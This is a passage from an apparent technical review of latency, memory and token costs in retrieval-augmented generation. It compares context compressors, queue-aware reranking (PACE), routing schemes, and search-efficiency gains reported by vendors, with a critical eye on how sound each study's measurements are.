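A selector saves time only if it takes less time than the reader saves on the shorter input. Vabbilisetty, Boddepalli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Static RAG* on one Nvidia T4, a cheap graphics processor with 16 GB of memory. A smaller model deleted about half of the text before the reader, Llama-3-8B, processed it. For an input of 3,100 words, the deletion took 1.33 seconds and cut the reader's time from 9.27 to 7.29 seconds, so the total time fell by 6.9%.

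They calculate that the gain disappears at about 4,332 words, because the compressor's time grows faster than the text does. That figure is doubtful because it uses the 1.98-second saving they measured at 3,100 words, although in their model savings grow in proportion to length. With proportional savings, the compressor would still save time overall up to about 13,000 words. They fitted the compressor's time to only 21 documents and accept that the threshold will differ on other hardware.

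Memory was a bigger problem than time. The reader crashed on 65% of inputs when it received the full text. When the compressor shared the processor, 18% of runs crashed. A keyword filter, which needs no graphics memory, took about 3 milliseconds, and it never crashed when the input had a fixed limit. Their Tri-Metric Router therefore sends short texts to the reader whole, compresses most medium ones and uses the keyword filter on long ones. On a small machine, extraction can be necessary to get any answer. They expect the compressor's problems to disappear on a processor with 40 GB.

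In a busy system, delay also depends on how long questions wait in queues. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *Less can be More*, simulated users sending questions at random times to a system with a reranker and a reader, Qwen2.5-3B, on separate processors. With 100 candidate passages per question, the queue for the reranker caused most of the delay once one question arrived per second. With 50 candidates, the queue for the reader caused most of it. A pruning model between the two shortened the reader's queue but helped little overall when questions were already waiting for the reranker.

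Cai and Zafarani's method, PACE, estimates how long each queue will take to clear and sends fewer candidates to the reranker when the reranker's queue is longer, down to a minimum of 20. To avoid losing evidence, it first reorders the candidates by repeatedly picking the passage that covers the most of what remains of the question, giving extra weight to passages that resemble the top results. That could move the Thames passage up through its link to the London one.

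On HotpotQA, the five passages that reached the reader included all the evidence for 41% of questions when the reranker scored all 100 candidates in their original order, and for 62% when it scored PACE's best 50. Nearly all of the gain came from the reordering, since PACE reached 61% with 80 candidates. Cai and Zafarani measured recall and delay but not answers, and they used only questions whose evidence was among the 100 candidates.

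Joint scoring reads far fewer tokens than judging each span separately in full context, and DEX-Comp shortens the wait for an answer by compressing documents in advance. More work at query time does not guarantee better results. In *AutoRAGBench* (2026), coding agents built their own retrieval systems, which took 1.4 to 5.8 times as long to find evidence as a reference system, which took 0.35 seconds. Five of the eight systems on the paper's speed and accuracy chart were both slower and less accurate than at least one other system on the chart.

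### What developers report

Companies that sell search tools report larger gains than most controlled experiments do. Their tests can show that a whole system became cheaper or more accurate on one workload, but several parts of the system usually changed at once.

The result closest to plain deletion comes from Anthropic. According to Salle and colleagues, it reported that clearing old tool results improved performance on an internal test of agentic search by 29%. In Salle and colleagues' own tests, combining clearing with summarising scored about the same as summarising alone. The tasks may explain the difference, since a search agent collects many more pages that it never needs again.

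Elastic had a model extract facts from the documents in advance, so that the agent could query them instead of the raw text. Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 60% to 70% and then to 92%, with up to 75% fewer input tokens than standard retrieval. But most of the rise from 70% to 92% came from feeding the agent's wrong answers back to the extractor, so the 92% is weak evidence of how well the extracted facts would work on new questions.

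Pinecone compared its product Nexus with an ordinary search agent on 30 questions about whether mobile-network standards require what a patent claims. Nexus used 5,900 tokens per question instead of 201,000 and took 44 seconds instead of 187. The token saving is too large to be due to chance, but Nexus's lead in accuracy, 66% against 52.7%, amounts to four questions and could be.

Mistral AI reports up to a third fewer tokens for its search agent, and a rise from 6.3% to 51.9% on questions that combine tables from several documents. The 6.3% baseline suggests that the ordinary system could hardly find or read the tables, a retrieval failure that trimming would not fix. LightOn's *Fewer Tokens, Better Answers* (2026) used the same model and questions but gave the agent either a folder of research papers or a search tool. The agent with the search tool used 36% fewer tokens and won 75% of blind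 comparisons. This design is cleaner, but it tests navigation as well as noise, because the agent with the folder also had to work out where to look.

*Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) compared two search systems on the same 132 customer-support cases and the same documents, but the systems differed in several ways, which makes the effect of any one part hard to isolate. One ran inside an agent that could search again when it noticed a gap, while the other ran in a fixed script that could not search once it had begun to write. The limits on queries and documents also differed. The source counts were not comparable, because the agent's count included every article it opened, while the script's included only those in its final evidence.
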